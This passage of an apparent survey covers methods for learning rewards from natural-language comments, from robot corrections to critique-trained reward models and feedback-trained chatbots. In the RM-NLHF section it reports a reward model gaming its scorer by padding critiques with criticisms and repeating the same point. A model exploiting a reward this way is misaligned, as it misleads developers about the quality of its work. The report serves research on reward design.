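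Unlike the loss for the choice of topic, this formula always depends on what the person saw. It works only for comments that would improve the motion, since the product is negative for the others, and it doesn't cover the case where the person says nothing. The robot uses the formula only to choose motions and still learns the final reward from the two losses, so the system models the same commenter in two different ways.

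In both simulations, the robot learned faster from comments than from comparisons, and faster still when it chose which motions to show. Choosing motions by this formula worked about as well as, or slightly better than, methods that train several reward models and look for disagreement between them.

### Twenty people and a spoon

Yang and colleagues also tested comments with ten people and a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The arm had to take a spoon from a hook above the stove without passing over a pan. Each participant typed 20 comments on single motions and compared 20 pairs of motions. Half the group started with comments and half with comparisons. After every five answers, participants rated the motion that the robot currently ranked highest.

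Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher with comments (p < 0.05). Scores in the final survey were 23.9% higher on average. Participants also needed 11.3% less time per answer, even though they had to type, because they watched one motion instead of two. The survey asked which aspects of each method they found satisfactory:

| Aspect | Comments | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
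| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Unlike typical robot owners, these people rated their experience of machine learning at 4.1 out of 5 on average and had just practised giving comments in another experiment with the same arm. Their guidelines were to aim for the spoon and avoid the pan, so only speed was left to their own preference. The sample comments were "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon", one for each feature in the training sentences. The study therefore shows that people can teach a robot with comments when they know what it can interpret, but it gives little evidence of what they would mention unprompted.

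Hirota and colleagues recruited another ten people to compare motions chosen by the robot with motions chosen at random. Survey scores were 8.31% higher when the robot chose, but the difference in how people rated the learned motions was not statistically significant. The robot had only 32 recorded motions to choose from and showed 20, so both methods must have shown many of the same ones.

### Starting from a language model's guesses

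A person may be able to describe what they want before the robot moves at all. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, use a language model to turn such a description into candidate reward weights. For a driver who wants a safe, scenic route and isn't in a hurry, the model might propose a high weight on safety and a low one on time. It does this several times, and the spread of its answers shows how uncertain it is. The program then asks the person to compare routes, and the person can add an explanation. The beliefs about the weights w become

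P(w | rankings, words) ∝ P(rankings | w) × P(w | words)

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of the rankings. Weights are more probable given the words when they are close to those the language model proposed. When the person explains a choice, the program adds the explanation to the language model's input.

MAPLE has no explicit comment model, because its language model converts the words directly into weights. A driver's failure to mention scenery may affect those weights, but a designer can't see or adjust how. The formula also treats a choice and its explanation as separate evidence. If a driver picks route A and adds that it looks safer, the choice and the comment come from one judgement, which the program may count twice.

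Mahmud and colleagues tested the program on routes from real road maps and on a simulated household robot. The table gives results after five comparisons. Accuracy is the share of new comparisons that the program predicted correctly. Extra cost is how much worse its plans were than the best plans under the true preferences. Its scale differs between the two tasks.

| Learner | Routes: accuracy | Routes: extra cost | Household: accuracy | Household: extra cost |
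|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 79% | 0.66 | 82% | 1.40 |
| With Mistral-7B | 85% | 0.34 | 92% | 0.67 |
| With GPT-4o | 88% | 0.22 | 87% | 0.89 |
| With GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 0.29 | 83% | 3.90 |
| With Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 0.26 | 87% | 1.00 |
| With Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 0.27 | 85% | 0.55 |

Language helped most when there were few comparisons. For some household instructions, though, GPT-4o-mini proposed badly wrong weights, and the resulting plans were much worse than those from comparisons alone. These language models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

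On the routing task, the program's estimates of the relative weights hardly improved as it asked more questions. Most of the benefit of language seems to have come from the opening description, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations. The people were also simulated, and some of their descriptions came close to listing the weights. One, for example, wanted safe and scenic routes with "a moderate focus on speed". In the household task, the simulated person always named the feature that had influenced the choice most.

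People can also skip a question and explain why it was too hard. A language model reads these remarks and predicts which of the most informative questions the person could answer. With a long list of questions, the share of selected questions that the person can answer is

a × y / (a × y + (1 − a) × n)

where a is the share of answerable questions on the list, y is how often the language model approves an answerable question, and n is how often it approves an unanswerable one. On the routing task, a was 43%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a y of 72% and an n of 38%. The formula predicts 59%, and the experiment gave 58%. Mistral-7B approved unanswerable questions slightly more often than answerable ones, so using it would have made the selection worse.

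### Correcting one motion or stating a lasting preference

A robot that interprets a comment correctly still has to determine how long it applies. "Lower" may apply only to the current attempt, because the gripper has just missed the spoon, while "slower" may be how the owner wants every delivery. In the terms of the mushroom studies, the speaker's horizon is unknown.

Treating a correction as a lasting preference can make a robot ignore something its owner cares about. Suppose she wants it to carry a cup past her laptop at a distance of 30 centimetres. The robot passes at 10 centimetres and she says "further away", then it passes at 60 and she says "closer". If its reward is distance multiplied by a weight, the first comment implies a positive weight and the second an equally negative one. The weight that best fits both is zero, so the robot ignores distance. A robot that only corrected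 each motion would have ended up between 10 and 60 centimetres. A reward that peaks at a certain distance would fit both comments, but the robot would need to have such a feature or learn it.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) measured what happens when a robot repeats a correction. The robots used neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. After a failure, a researcher watched the recording and wrote a correction such as "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s". GPT-5 mini converted it into an axis, a direction, a size and a time window, and a program added the corresponding push to the robot's movements.

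One task was to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. The robot succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts without help. When the program applied the same correction to all 50, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but spoiled 8 of the 41 successes, so the total fell to 38. In another test, the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, which made it repeatedly miss its grasp in a similar way. Writing one correction for each run of ten attempts raised its success from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. A single correction can therefore work across many attempts if the same error recurs.

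Kwon and colleagues assume that a person can judge the direction, size and timing of an error from a video. Their robot learns no reward, so they don't use what the person chooses to comment on as evidence. They note that every new task or change of setting needs a new sentence. A system like that of Yang and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it would treat "move lower" as a reason to prefer low motions in general.

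Abi Nader and colleagues' driving system treats each remark as a request to move the car's weights towards the driver's own. It also turns every correction into a lasting change. It treats her preferences as fixed throughout the session, and it doesn't infer that the features she mentions matter more to her than the others. If a driver says "move to the right lane" to avoid a cone, the car could learn to favour the right lane long after passing the cone. Her steering helps to prevent this by showing that she was also moving away from the cone. The 15 drivers without special training found the system that combined remarks and steering easier to understand (p = 0.023) and more collaborative (p = 0.029) than one that learned only from steering, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

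A lasting preference may also apply to more objects than the person named. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, a system that revises a robot's list of features and uses a language model to work out which other objects the preference covers. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to all electronic devices, and remove a feature about a wooden bowl. FLEX assumes that a comment depends on which features the person cares about and which ones the robot already uses, but not on the features' weights, so it ignores the "even" in "stay even further away from the laptop".

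Revising the feature list in several ways helped when the robot had to retain preferences over a series of corrections. The researchers gave simulated robot arms five corrections in a row and changed the objects on the table between them. FLEX performed well throughout, while systems that could only add features or only remove them got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve people then typed their own corrections for the same kind of series and rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than either alternative (p = 0.006 and p = 0.031). They were trying to match a target motion shown beside the robot's, so their comments didn't express personal preferences.

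Removing features is risky because the language model has to infer whether each one is still relevant from a comment that may not mention it. It can use common sense to keep the cup upright when the owner talks only about her laptop. The researchers acknowledge that this common sense fails for personal or unusual preferences, which are the ones an owner most needs to teach.

A robot can also ask about what a person's teaching leaves unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this for people who teach by demonstration. If someone's demonstrations move a cup past a laptop at many different distances, she may not care about the distance, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot detects features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance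 to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after hearing this than after receiving no guidance or watching the robot move. A robot could similarly ask whether "slow down" was meant for one delivery or for all of them, but none of these systems does.

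## Training reward models for language models on written critiques

Companies that train chatbots can pay annotators to compare tens of thousands of pairs of answers and explain their choices in writing, whereas a robot usually has to learn from the few dozen comments its owner is willing to give. Developers can train a chatbot directly on the annotators' critiques, or use them to train a reward model that writes its own critiques.

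Most reward models for text read a prompt and an answer and return a number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, writes a critique of them, and then picks the better one. Writing the critique first lets the model check a fact or count words before it decides, and lets developers read the model's reasons.

Training usually rewards only the verdict. The model writes several critiques of each pair of answers, and each critique gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the annotators' preference and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the critiques that scored above the average for that pair more likely. Because there are only two possible verdicts, an unsound critique will often end in the right one. Suppose a model correctly identifies what is wrong in 60% of pairs and picks a verdict at random in the rest. It gives the right verdict 80% of the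 time, and a quarter of those right verdicts are due to chance. If it had to pick the best of ten answers instead, and still identified what was wrong 60% of the time, only about 6% of its right verdicts would be due to chance.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for adverts of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. Annotators preferred the second of two sets because the first left out the game's name, ran over the limit and used hashtags. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second set, but it praised the emoji and a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. The larger model o3 checked the length and found three of the annotators' four points.

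Training on verdicts alone can make critiques worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a model this way, the share of the points in its critiques that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, whose method is called RM-NLHF, measured how often correct verdicts come with poor critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared critiques by several models with critiques by human annotators. Among critiques with correct verdicts, 26% of Gemini's own, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a much smaller model's failed the comparison. These percentages probably include some sound critiques, because a critique could fail just by raising different faults from the annotator's. On maths problems, correct answers hardly ever came with wrong reasoning.

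### Rewarding critiques that resemble a person's

RM-NLHF adds a bonus for critiques that resemble a human one. A separate language model, GPT-5 mini, reads both critiques and lists the decisive arguments in each, meaning those strong enough to justify the verdict alone. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, only that error counts on the human side. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same answer. The scorer then calculates

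precision = matches / arguments in the model's critique

recall = matches / arguments in the human critique

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A critique with the wrong verdict gets a reward of 0. One with the right verdict gets 1, or 1 + λ if its F1 is above 0.5, where λ is the bonus. Output in the wrong format gets −1.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* chose this measure using 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. The table shows how often each scoring method agreed with their labels.

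| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the critique without a human one | 73.5% | 49.0% |
| Compare all arguments, by recall | 93.9% | 81.6% |
| Compare all arguments, by F1 | 85.7% | 77.6% |
| Compare all arguments, by precision | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| Compare decisive arguments, by F1 | 91.8% | 85.7% |

The researchers chose GPT-5 mini with decisive arguments because it was much cheaper than Gemini. It was correct on 42 of the 49 critiques (85.71%), but with so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

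Recall did well in this test, but it failed in training because the model learned to list as many criticisms as it could. F1 discourages this by lowering a critique's score when it contains unmatched arguments. The model later learned to exploit the scoring by repeating the same criticism, so the researchers told the scorer to give repetitive critiques zero.

Human critiques were available for only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs. For the others, the researchers trained a second network, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the model's critique. MetaRM learned from the pairs with human critiques and was updated throughout the model's training, because the style of the model's critiques changed as it improved. A version frozen before the model's training began became less accurate over time. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse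 than giving no bonus, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent rewards.

On seven benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better answer, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 63.4%. (The published average of 64.8% leaves out one benchmark.) Training the same model without the bonus lowered the average to 61.6%. A 32-billion-parameter version reached 73.0%, close to GPT-5's 74.6%.

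The benefit looks larger when the reward model trains a chatbot. Language models judged the chatbot trained with RM-NLHF better on 52% of prompts and the one trained with the verdict-only reward model better on 39%. RM-NLHF's critiques also used more varied language, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 after training on verdicts alone, and relied less on stock praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

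Wang, Liu and colleagues use a stricter comparison. They split human critiques into separate points, match each to at most one of the model's points, and reward average precision:

AP = (sum of the precision at each matched point) / (number of human points)

The precision at a matched point is the share of the model's points so far that have matched, so the model gets a higher reward if it puts the annotators' points first. The researchers multiply this by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. A right verdict with no matching points therefore gets no reward, whereas in RM-NLHF it still gets 1. *R-Align* (2026) also gives no reward for a right verdict unless another model approves the reasons.

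Training with this reward instead of on verdicts alone raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on one benchmark and from 75.7% to 82.0% on another, and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

### Turning critiques into criteria

A similarity score rates a model's critique without showing what the critique missed. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to train MetaCritic, a helper with two parts. The rubric generator reads a prompt and two answers and lists one to five points that a good critique should make, such as "Response A leaves out the product's name". The verifier checks a critique against this list and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect.

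To create training data, a larger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned human critiques into lists of points. The rubric generator learns to produce such lists without seeing the human critiques, so it can also write them for pairs that nobody has critiqued. The score for a critique is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With two matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. If the critique had left out the point it got wrong, the score would be 0.67, so a wrong claim costs more than an omission. As in RM-NLHF, only critiques with the right verdict earn this bonus.

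EnGRICH also uses the labels when all eight of the model's critiques of a pair reach the wrong verdict. All eight then get a reward of 0, so the model has no better critique to learn from. EnGRICH shows the model one of these critiques with the labelled points and prompts it to revise the critique, without revealing the right verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original.

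The rubric generator also keeps learning during training. It gets a higher reward when its rubric scores critiques with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones. For pairs with a human critique, its rubric should also rank critiques with equally correct verdicts in the same order as a rubric based on the human critique would.

Li and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 without. They then used the Gemma reward models to train a small chatbot for 100 steps. The first row of the table shows the models before any of this training.

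| Reward model's training | Seven benchmarks, Qwen | Seven benchmarks, Gemma | Chatbot: following instructions | Chatbot: general quality | Chatbot: creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Average precision | 65.9 | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

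EnGRICH did best in every column and was the only method that improved the chatbot's ability to follow instructions. The comparison is unfair to average precision, which could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. RM-NLHF had all 60,000 pairs but did about as well as training on verdicts alone, although its developers had found a clear benefit. They had used more data and different base models, and researchers who rerun a competitor's method seldom tune it as carefully as their own.

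Human critiques explain only part of EnGRICH's advantage. When Li and colleagues stopped training the rubric generator after its initial training on human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 66.7, slightly below the score for verdicts alone. In the full method, most of the generator's later training used pairs with only a verdict. The critiques seem to have given the generator a useful start, but it needed a lot of training on ordinary comparisons to write criteria that worked elsewhere.

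### When a true criticism costs reward

An annotator, like a robot's owner, mentions only some of what is wrong. Suppose a chatbot's answer about cleaning a coffee machine recommends bleach, leaves out rinsing, and tells the user to keep the machine plugged in. All three are serious faults, but the annotator mentions only the bleach. The table shows how different critiques that reach the right verdict would score if EnGRICH's list also contained only the bleach.

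| Faults the model names, in order | RM-NLHF's F1 | RM-NLHF's bonus | Average precision | Keypoint-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Bleach, rinsing | 0.67 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Bleach, rinsing, plug | 0.5 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Rinsing, plug, bleach | 0.5 | No | 0.33 | 1 |
| Rinsing, plug | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |

Under RM-NLHF, a critique that names all three faults receives a reward of 1, the same as a lucky guess, while one that stops after naming the bleach receives 1 + λ. Training compares critiques of the same pair, so it would make the complete critique less likely. Average precision penalises the other faults only if the critique names them before the bleach.

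The problem doesn't average out over many annotators if they tend to leave out the same things. Suppose they mention bleach 90% of the time and each of the other two faults 20% of the time, independently. Even if the scorer treats none of the faults as fatal, a model that names only the bleach gets the bonus 86% of the time, and a model that names all three gets it 33% of the time. The bonus therefore trains the reward model to predict what an annotator would mention rather than to find every serious fault.

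*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* neither measures nor corrects this effect, but its test on 49 critiques hints at it. When Gemini compared all arguments, recall agreed with the hand labels in 46 cases and precision in only 39. Models that often raise true points annotators left out would produce this gap, because precision penalises additional arguments and recall ignores them. When Gemini compared only decisive arguments, recall agreed in 45 cases and precision in 44. Restricting the comparison to decisive arguments may therefore remove much of the problem, though 49 cases are too few to be sure.

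EnGRICH avoids the direct penalty because Keypoint-F1 ignores anything outside the list, so a model can also add false criticisms without losing its bonus. The list may include faults that an annotator missed, because the rubric generator works from the answers. If the list had all three faults, a critique naming only the bleach would score 0.5 and one naming all three would score 1.

However, the rubric generator was first trained to imitate lists based on human critiques, so it may have learned to omit what annotators usually omit. Its later training rewards lists that separate right verdicts from wrong ones, which a list can do without being complete. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check whether the listed points were true, but they note that this doesn't measure what the lists omit.

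A better reward would check each unmatched criticism against the answers and penalise only the false ones. GPT-5 mini could not have done this reliably, since it was right about only half of the critiques when it had no human critique to compare them with. Current models would probably do much better. Developers could also combine several annotators' critiques. This would help catch faults that some annotators mention, but not those that nearly everyone leaves out.

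### What annotators were asked to write

All three methods learn from the same collection of human critiques, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) openly released in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. It covers 40,476 pairs of answers to general, scientific, programming and multilingual prompts. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and three to five of them judged each pair.

Annotators recorded which answer was better and by how much, then justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They also wrote 50 to 250 words about how helpful each answer was, without mentioning the other answer. Because the justification had to be so short, annotators probably left out some of the faults they noticed.

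The guidelines also influenced what annotators mentioned. The guidelines gave priority to whether an answer followed the instructions and got its facts right, and then to clarity. Annotators were to use length and complexity of language mostly to break ties. They ticked boxes for particular faults, such as missing information or repetition, and had to avoid vague statements. For code, they also had to check whether the answer included enough explanatory comments.

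An analysis of the justifications in the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collection suggests that such guidelines work. A language model classified 90.1% of the justifications as mentioning qualities close to those in the guidelines, 5.9% as mentioning style, and 1.4% as mentioning whether the answer agreed with the user. An annotator's silence about tone is therefore weak evidence that tone doesn't matter to that person. If the guidelines discourage remarks about tone regardless of the annotator's taste, the silence is close to ignorable in Rubin's sense. But the guidelines also told annotators how to choose, so even their choices may not reflect what they would want from a chatbot at home.

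Wang, Liu and colleagues turned 1,000 of these pairs into a test. GPT-5 combined the annotators' comments on each pair into a list of separate faults, leaving out praise, vague remarks and points on which annotators contradicted each other. The lists contain 4.4 faults on average. The researchers also had three annotators critique each of 350 pairs of creative texts, and kept the 207 pairs on which the annotators agreed. The annotators disagreed on two fifths of the pairs, which suggests that agreement is hard to reach on creative writing, but the paper doesn't specify whether they disagreed about verdicts or reasons.

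### Whether two annotators raise the same point

None of these papers reports how often two annotators criticise the same thing. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report an agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this is agreement on preferences, and two people can prefer the same answer for different reasons. They also calculated it after removing the annotators who disagreed most with the others on each pair, and the pairs on which the remaining annotators still disagreed strongly.

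Wang, Liu and colleagues print shortened comments on two pairs of answers. The first pair responded to a question about the plot of a television series. One annotator noticed that one answer invented a murder investigation and that the other included an irrelevant detail. Another annotator objected to an invented motive, and the third found the same answer confusing and repetitive. Each of the four faults in the final list came from only one annotator. The second pair concerned a rumour about Margaret Thatcher. Two of the three annotators objected to the same unsupported claim, but only one complained about a digression on metaphors.

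Two examples are too few to establish a rate, but they affect how to interpret one of the paper's main results. Wang, Liu and colleagues let each of 19 language models make up to five points per pair, and the best models found only about 40% of the faults on the human lists, which combine several people's comments. The researchers conclude that language models can't yet replace human annotators. But if three annotators wrote each list and every fault came from only one of them, as in the television example, the average annotator would have found a third of the faults.

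Researchers could settle this with the existing data by matching each annotator's points against a list made from the other annotators' comments. This would show how well a person does on the same test and give the first estimate of how often an annotator leaves out a fault that others mentioned.

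## Training language models directly on comments and user replies

Developers can also use comments without building a reward model. The language model reads a comment on its answer, revises the answer, and then learns to give the revised version straight away. Language models are already good at acting on a request such as "make it shorter" within a conversation, but training has to make the improvement last when the comment is no longer in the prompt.

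### Imitating the revised answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, called this method imitation learning from language feedback and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators read a summary by a version of GPT-3 that could follow instructions, and commented on its most important shortcoming. The model wrote five revisions in response to each comment. The researchers then asked the same model whether each revision incorporated the comment, and kept the one with the highest probability of a "yes". Finally, they trained the basic version of GPT-3 to minimise

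loss = −log P(revised summary | post)

Neither the comment nor the original summary appears in this loss, so the trained model has to write the better summary from the post alone.

The researchers used 5,000 training examples. The table shows how often people preferred each method's summaries to ones that annotators had written.

| Method | Preferred to a human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
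| Imitating its original summaries | 27.3% |
| Imitating human summaries | 28.9% |
| Imitating revised summaries | 31.3% |
| Imitating revised summaries, then picking the best of 64 with a reward model | 50.8% |

The comments helped only modestly. Imitating revisions beat imitating the originals by 4 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.7. People preferred the revision to the original 64% of the time when the model had a comment to work from, and 59% of the time even when it had none.

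The reward model in the last row was trained on ordinary comparisons. Using it alone to pick the best of 64 summaries beat every imitation method, but this requires generating all 64 for each post. Combining it with training on revisions worked best, which suggests that the comments and the comparisons contained different information.

Training a model to imitate revised answers also treats anything the comment didn't mention as approved. For example, a comment on the chatbot's answer about cleaning a coffee machine may mention only the bleach. The revision may then replace the bleach with vinegar but still leave out rinsing and tell the user to keep the machine plugged in. The model learns to reproduce these two faults along with the rest of the text. Scheurer and colleagues asked annotators for only one shortcoming per summary, so their silence about a second one was no sign of approval.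 Further rounds of comments would let them raise it.

When the answer is a computer program, tests can check all of it. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) trained one model to repair faulty Python programs using annotators' comments, and kept only the repairs that passed every test. Training a second model on 78 of these repairs raised the share of problems it solved at the first attempt from 26% to 36%. Training it on the annotators' own repairs instead raised the share to 33%, and training it on the reference solutions lowered it to 22%. With only 100 test problems, the difference between 33% and 36% means little.

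Comments and repairs by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, reached 25% at best. Chen and colleagues read 50 comments from each source and found that people's comments raised 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's raised 1.1. Formatting errors came up in 36% of people's comments but only 14% of InstructGPT's. Another 14% of InstructGPT's comments identified nothing to fix, although every program had failed its tests. However, repairs succeeded less often when a comment raised several bugs. Current models are far better at finding bugs, but they may still mention different ones than a person would.

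### Learning from the revision and from the comment

A model trained by imitation learns only from the revisions that a developer keeps. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which can also learn from revisions that fail. Llama-3.1-8B answered a question, received a comment and tried again. Each attempt earned a reward, such as 1 for a correct solution. The first answer matters most, because users would rather not have to ask twice. On most tasks, simply rewarding both attempts improved that answer little more than ordinary training without comments did.

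Song and colleagues' self-distillation method trains the model to give its second answer in response to the original question. The update depends on

A = R(second answer) − average R(first answers)

where R is the reward. If A is positive, training makes the second answer more likely as a reply to the question alone, and if A is negative, less likely. Suppose the model tries a puzzle eight times and is right twice, but gets all eight right after reading comments. Each second answer then has A = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The usual practice is to subtract the average reward of the second answers instead. This gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from comments that had worked perfectly.

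In principle, the update should also correct for the model having written its second answers with a comment in the prompt. This correction made training unstable, and the researchers got better results by leaving it out and accepting some bias.

Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the comment. It adds a second loss to ordinary reinforcement learning:

loss = −log P(comment | question, answer)

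Training on comments helps most when the model nearly always fails. Before training, Llama found the shortest path in only 3.4% of puzzles. Every failed attempt earns a reward of zero, which doesn't show what went wrong, but each also comes with a comment that might. Researchers tried similar methods for dialogue in 2016, under the name forward prediction.

The table shows how well the model's first answers did after training. The puzzle and maths figures are percentages of correct answers, and the writing scores are out of 10.

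| Task | Before training | Rewards only, one attempt | Rewards only, two attempts with a comment | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Competition maths | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| Stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
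| General writing | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat training on rewards alone in every row. The gains were very large on two of the puzzles but only a few points on maths, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. On the matrix puzzle, rewarding both attempts was nearly enough.

Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the one in training, wrote all of these comments. When the researchers replaced each comment with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on the logic puzzles and on maths, so the content of the comments mattered. But the comments may have conveyed some of the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems, which ordinary users often couldn't supply. Song and colleagues acknowledge that real comments may be noisy or subjective and would probably need filtering.

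### Predicting comments without knowing what people want

Feedback modelling learns a comment model of a kind, but one that doesn't depend on the person's reward weights w. It learns an average over everybody who comments:

P(comment | question, answer) = Σ P(w) × P(comment | w, question, answer)

where the sum runs over the possible weights. This average combines what people want with what they tend to mention. Suppose that 30% of users complain when an answer is chatty. Perhaps 30% dislike chatty answers and always say so, or perhaps 90% dislike them and a third of those say so. The best prediction is the same in both cases, but only in the second should a developer make the chatbot less chatty for everyone.

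In Song and colleagues' experiments, a separate reward determined which answers were good, so the model didn't have to learn this from the comments. The problem would be serious with human comments and no such reward. It would also affect a model that criticises its own answers. Song and colleagues' model could comment on its answer and then revise it, which improved its results for a few rounds. If it were trained on human comments, it would tend to overlook the faults that people usually don't mention. A reward model trained to match annotators' critiques may do the same.

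### Treating a follow-up as a request for a better answer

Users already comment on chatbots' answers without being paid to. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. A language model picked out messages in which the user asked again and gave feedback, such as "make them creative". Llama-3.1-8B then revised the earlier answer to take the message into account. Each revision and original became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

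loss = −log σ(β [log P(revised)/P₀(revised) − log P(original)/P₀(original)])

Here P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. In effect, this is the usual loss for comparisons with β log(P/P₀) as the reward. Faults that both answers share largely cancel out. If the user complains only about bleach, the pair contains almost no evidence about rinsing, whereas imitation would have treated the missing rinsing step as correct.

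A language model also summarised each user's earlier messages as a list of up to five preferences, which the researchers called a persona and added to the prompt. For each request without a follow-up, Llama wrote 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona picked the best and the worst as a training pair.

The table compares these methods with versions that did not use what the user had said. The first column of results comes from OpenAI's o3, which inferred a user's preferences from past conversations and judged whether that user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original. The second comes from AlpacaEval, a standard test with no information about the user.

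| Training | Preferred for this user | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites from scratch, ignoring the user's reply | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's reply | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without a persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with a persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement from rewriting came without using the user's reply. Rewriting from scratch gained 13.8 points in the first test, and using the reply added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval the reply added only half a point, so it seems to have helped mainly in matching what particular users wanted. Ten people preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the replies from that of rewriting.

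The method depends heavily on filtering. Guided rewrites gained 23.4 points in the user-based test with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. Jin and colleagues discarded every rewrite that an existing reward model scored below the original, along with the user complaint behind it. This may exclude some of the preferences that developers most need to learn about.

Some training pairs also rest on doubtful evidence. One user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes saw it. The researchers give the second question as an example of feedback on the first answer, but the user may have been satisfied and curious to know more. The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones by Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. A user who complained that an essay was too short had therefore never seen the essay in the training pair. Llama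 was given the surrounding conversation when it wrote the replacement, but it may not have repeated the mistake.

### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, keep the answer that the user saw and don't generate a new one. Their method calculates how the user's reply would have changed the probability of each word. (Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The score for word i is

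Aᵢ = log P(wordᵢ | conversation, reply, earlier words) − log P(wordᵢ | conversation, earlier words)

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that the answer should have been only yes or no. Suppose reading this objection lowers the model's probability of "water" after "YES," from 60% to 3%. The word's score is log(0.03/0.6) = −3.0, so training makes it much less likely. If "YES" rises from 80% to 90%, its score is +0.12, and training makes it slightly more likely.

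Kleine Buening and colleagues connect the method to rewards through a model of the user. They assume that people are more likely to send replies with a higher reward, and that a language model reading a reply updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The score for a whole answer is then

log P(reply | conversation, answer) − log P(reply | conversation)

They call these assumptions idealised. If the assumption about Bayes' rule were literally true, complaints could have the opposite of their intended effect. Suppose half of all replies are complaints, but 90% of replies to long-winded answers are. A complaint is then evidence that the answer was long-winded. A long-winded answer would score log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 after a complaint, and training would encourage long-winded answers. The method avoids this by prompting the model to use the user's message as guidance, so the model treats a complaint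 as an instruction.

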